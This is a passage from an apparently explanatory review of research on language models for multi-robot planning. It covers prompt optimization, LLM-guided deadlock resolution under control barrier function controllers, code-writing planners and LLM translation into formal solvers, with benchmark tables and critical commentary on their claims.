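| Warehouse | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
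| BoxLift | 0.31 | 0.90 | Full score | Not run |

The best prompts tend to list each point that needs care separately, and scores fell when Chen and colleagues condensed those lists. This qualifies the earlier explanation that long prompts dilute the important information. Repetitive dialogue may have that effect, but adding clear rules may help even though it makes the prompt longer.

These results make comparisons of systems based on hand-written prompts harder to interpret. With GPT-4, better wording raised the Warehouse score by 35 percentage points, the largest gain in any task. HMAS-2 also had its largest lead over CMAS in Warehouse. Part of that lead may come from a CMAS prompt that was far from the best available, but the two studies use different measures, so the gain can't simply be subtracted from the lead.

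Better prompts might have helped HMAS-2 just as much, since its central model and its robots' models each have their own prompts. A fair test would require equal effort to find good prompts for every system. PROMST compares methods of prompt search, not arrangements of models, so it doesn't show whether better prompts would change the ranking of the four systems.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. Prompts optimized for one GPT model still beat the hand-written ones when used with the other, but each model did best with prompts optimized for it. A designer who switches to a new model may therefore need to optimize the prompts again.

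### Safety in the controller

Even with the optimized prompt, GPT-4 reached only about half the sub-goals in Warehouse. In *Foundation Models to the Rescue*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave the language model the narrower task of resolving deadlocks and left collision avoidance to a controller. In a deadlock, robots following their safety rules stop short of their goals and cannot free themselves.

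The robots in this study must keep a safe distance from obstacles and one another. They must also stay connected, so that information can pass between any two of them, either directly or through other robots. This means one robot stuck behind a wall can hold up the whole team.

The system detects a deadlock from two averages over the N robots, where pᵢ is a robot's position, ṗᵢ its velocity and gᵢ its goal:

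(1/N) Σ‖ṗᵢ‖ < 0.2 and (1/N) Σ‖pᵢ − gᵢ‖ > 0.4

The team is in deadlock if its average speed is low while its average distance from the goals is still large. The second condition prevents a false alarm when the robots have stopped because they have arrived.

The system then sends the model the positions of the robots, their goals and all the obstacles they have seen so far. A text model gets a list of coordinates, while a model that accepts images gets a map, plus the robots' positions and goals as text. The model names one robot as leader and gives it a series of waypoints. The nearest robot follows the leader, and each remaining robot follows the closest one already in the formation. After 100 time steps, the robots leave the formation and head for their own goals again.

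In teams of ten or more, a simple rule picks the robot closest to its goal as leader. The system also divides the team into clusters, each with its own sub-leader. The language model then supplies only the waypoints.

Throughout, a controller on each robot decides how it actually moves, using information about nearby robots and obstacles. It relies on a control barrier function, h, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The controller must choose movements that satisfy

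ḣ(x) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here x is the state of the robot and its neighbors, ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Suppose h is a robot's distance from a wall minus the minimum safe distance, and α(h) is h in matching units. A robot with three meters to spare can approach the wall at up to three meters per second. With half a meter to spare, it must slow to half a meter per second, and at the minimum safe distance it can't move any closer.

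Garg and colleagues train a neural network to represent h, together with a controller that should satisfy the condition. In Tech Briefs' *A training method for multiagent systems promises safe operation*, Fan says the group's work on such methods provides "a shield, or safety filter". MIT News' *MIT engineers help multirobot systems stay in the safety zone* says the training method can guarantee safe operation.

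That guarantee depends on the condition holding in every state the robots can reach. Training checks it only on sampled states, so a learned function can still fail in an unfamiliar situation. Garg and colleagues also assume that a robot can reach any commanded velocity instantly, which a heavy machine cannot do. A barrier function also does not ensure progress, because a robot that never moves can satisfy it.

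The tests used three kinds of simulated environment:

| Environment | Robots | Obstacles | Number of environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 5 | Walls at varied angles and positions | 20 |
| Maze | 25 | 100 | 20 |
| Larger maze | 50 | 375 | 11 |

The controller alone got stuck in every environment. The researchers had designed the rooms to cause this, so the results show how well the system recovers from deadlocks, not how often they occur.

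Garg and colleagues compared the language models with a planner based on A*, a standard algorithm for finding short paths, and with random choices of leader and waypoints. In every setting, random choices brought fewer than half the robots to their goals. In the rooms, A* did worse than GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus working from text, and in the mazes it did worse than most of the models. A classical planner built to route the whole connected team might have done better.

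An appendix contains an argument that the combined system cannot remain at a standstill. But the results with random waypoints show that robots can keep moving without reaching their destinations.

Text models generally brought more robots to their goals than image models, without needing more interventions. But their prompts grew as the robots discovered more obstacles, and in the 50-robot mazes the prompts exceeded the context windows of GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Image models used about 1,000 tokens per intervention in every environment, because new obstacles fit on the same map. Giving text models only the 50 most recent obstacle observations cut their token use at least tenfold. Most models became less effective, although GPT-4 did better with the shorter list.

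The researchers also tested four TurtleBots, small wheeled robots, in a room like the simulated ones. The robots completed the task when GPT-3.5 chose the leader and waypoints, but ended in deadlock with the controller alone. A motion-capture system tracked the robots and an external computer sent their commands, so the test did not depend on the robots' own sensors.

Querying a model takes time, and to address this limitation, Garg and colleagues suggest using smaller models that run locally, or predicting deadlocks before they happen. A slow answer is less dangerous here than in many systems, because the robots have almost stopped by the time the model gets the prompt. If the controller works as intended, a bad answer wastes time but doesn't cause a crash.

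### Plans written as code

A barrier function can keep robots apart, but it can't determine which robot should lift which box. Ordinary programs are good at such problems because they can search through many combinations and check each one. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, found that code could completely solve nearly half the tasks they reviewed from earlier papers. But simply telling a model to write code did not reliably improve its answers, and models often wrote programs that did little more than print a guess.

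Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Code-as-Symbolic-Planner*, tried to prevent this by giving the same language model three roles. The coder writes a program to find a plan. The checker writes and runs another program to test the plan. The guide uses the checker's results to accept the answer or tell the coder what to improve. A fixed script also looks for signs of real computation, such as loops and searches, and sends its results to the guide. After at most three rounds, the system accepts the latest answer.

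The paper illustrates this with Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order. The coder's first program only prints a list of moves. The guide suggests a search algorithm, but the next program takes too long to run. The guide then recommends A*, which explores promising moves first, and accepts the resulting program.

The researchers tested the method on seven tasks with 140 samples each and included HMAS-2 as a baseline. These are the success rates with GPT-4o:

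| Task | Question only | HMAS-2 | OpenAI Code Interpreter | Code-as-Symbolic-Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet | 27.5% | 50.7% | 76.7% | 74.2% |
| BoxLift | 6.4% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| Blocksworld | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 48.2% |
| Gridworld | 20.0% | 26.4% | 30.8% | 63.6% |
| Racecar paths | 18.6% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 59.3% |
| Shape formation | 8.6% | 12.9% | 37.1% | 41.4% |
| Drone paths | 15.7% | 20.7% | 45.7% | 62.1% |
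| Average | 13.9% | 20.0% | 34.3% | 52.3% |

In every task, HMAS-2 did better than asking GPT-4o directly but worse than the new method. However, its average doesn't measure team planning alone, because it includes Blocksworld and Gridworld. These tasks involve only one robot, so HMAS-2 ran them without feedback from robots' models.

OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which gives a model the option of writing and running code, did slightly better than the new method on both box tasks. Each difference is only about three samples and could easily be due to chance. The new method's higher average comes from the other five tasks, especially Blocksworld.

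The method's success also depends heavily on the model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the method raised the success rate from 7.1 to 86.4 percent on BoxLift but lowered it from 67.1 to 52.2 percent on BoxNet. With Mistral Large, the success rate on BoxLift reached only 5.7 percent. HMAS-2 was not tested with either model.

HMAS-2's scores are not directly comparable with those from the original study, including its perfect result in BoxLift. The 2025 paper assumes full knowledge of the environment, so the models don't have to infer weights from failed lifts. The test samples, prompts and underlying model also differ.

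Removing the checker lowered the average from 52.3 to 42.7 percent. The checker does a similar job to the robots' models in HMAS-2, but it tests the plan by running a program. The program can still be wrong, because the same language model writes it.

Chen and colleagues also tested the method on a physical version of BoxNet with two robot arms. It succeeded in all 20 runs, compared with nine of 20 when the model was given only the question. With six simulated arms, it succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, while the question-only approach always failed. The main weakness is speed, since some programs for the hardest problems exceeded the 50-second limit.

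### Leaving the search to a solver

Instead of writing the search algorithm itself, a language model can translate the task into a formal description for a symbolic planner, a program that finds plans by explicit search or constraint solving. The group's earlier AutoTAMP system translated instructions this way for an existing robot planner. Chen and colleagues point out that such systems need a carefully designed planner for each type of task.

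In *Planning anything with rigor*, Hao, Zhang and Fan (2025) addressed this with LLM-Based Formalized Programming (LLMFP). A language model identifies the decisions and constraints in a problem, then writes code that expresses them as an optimization problem for a general solver. "We thought that LLMs could allow nonexperts to use these solving algorithms," Fan says in MIT AeroAstro's *Researchers teach LLMs to solve complex planning challenges*.

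Across nine problems, including one on reducing the distance that warehouse robots travel, LLMFP averaged about 85 percent success, compared with 39 percent for the best baseline. The solver gives the right answer if the problem is stated correctly, so mistakes come from the translation. The model might omit the constraint that coffee shipments can't be negative. LLMFP has the model review its work for such gaps, but this doesn't guarantee that the translation is correct.

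Hao's (2025) thesis, *Reliable and Generalizable Real-World Planning with LLM-based Formalized Programming*, which Fan supervised, also describes a system for requests that can't be met. The system identifies which requirements conflict and suggests changes, whereas a model writing a plan directly might ignore one of the requirements.

The group has since extended the approach to images. Hao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation to Rules*, used two models that process images and text. A small, specially trained model describes the scene and predicts what actions would do. A larger model writes the rules, starting state and goal in a standard planning language. The system then tests random sequences of actions under the written rules and in the small model's simulation. Where the results differ, the larger model corrects what it wrote. Once they match, a conventional planner finds the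 plan.

On six grid-based tasks, this method succeeded on 70.0 percent of new problems with familiar graphics and 54.1 percent with unfamiliar ones. On two 3D tasks, one involving several robots, it averaged 86.4 and 79.8 percent. In MIT AeroAstro's *A better method for planning complex visual tasks*, Fan says generative models could eventually solve much harder problems by using "the right tools", but "there is still a long way to go".

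The small model is one remaining weakness, because it averaged only about 87 percent accuracy on the grid tasks even with familiar graphics. If it mistakes a blocked path for an open one and the written rules contain the same error, the comparison does not reveal it. The conventional planner can then produce a plan that follows the written rules but sends a robot into an obstacle.
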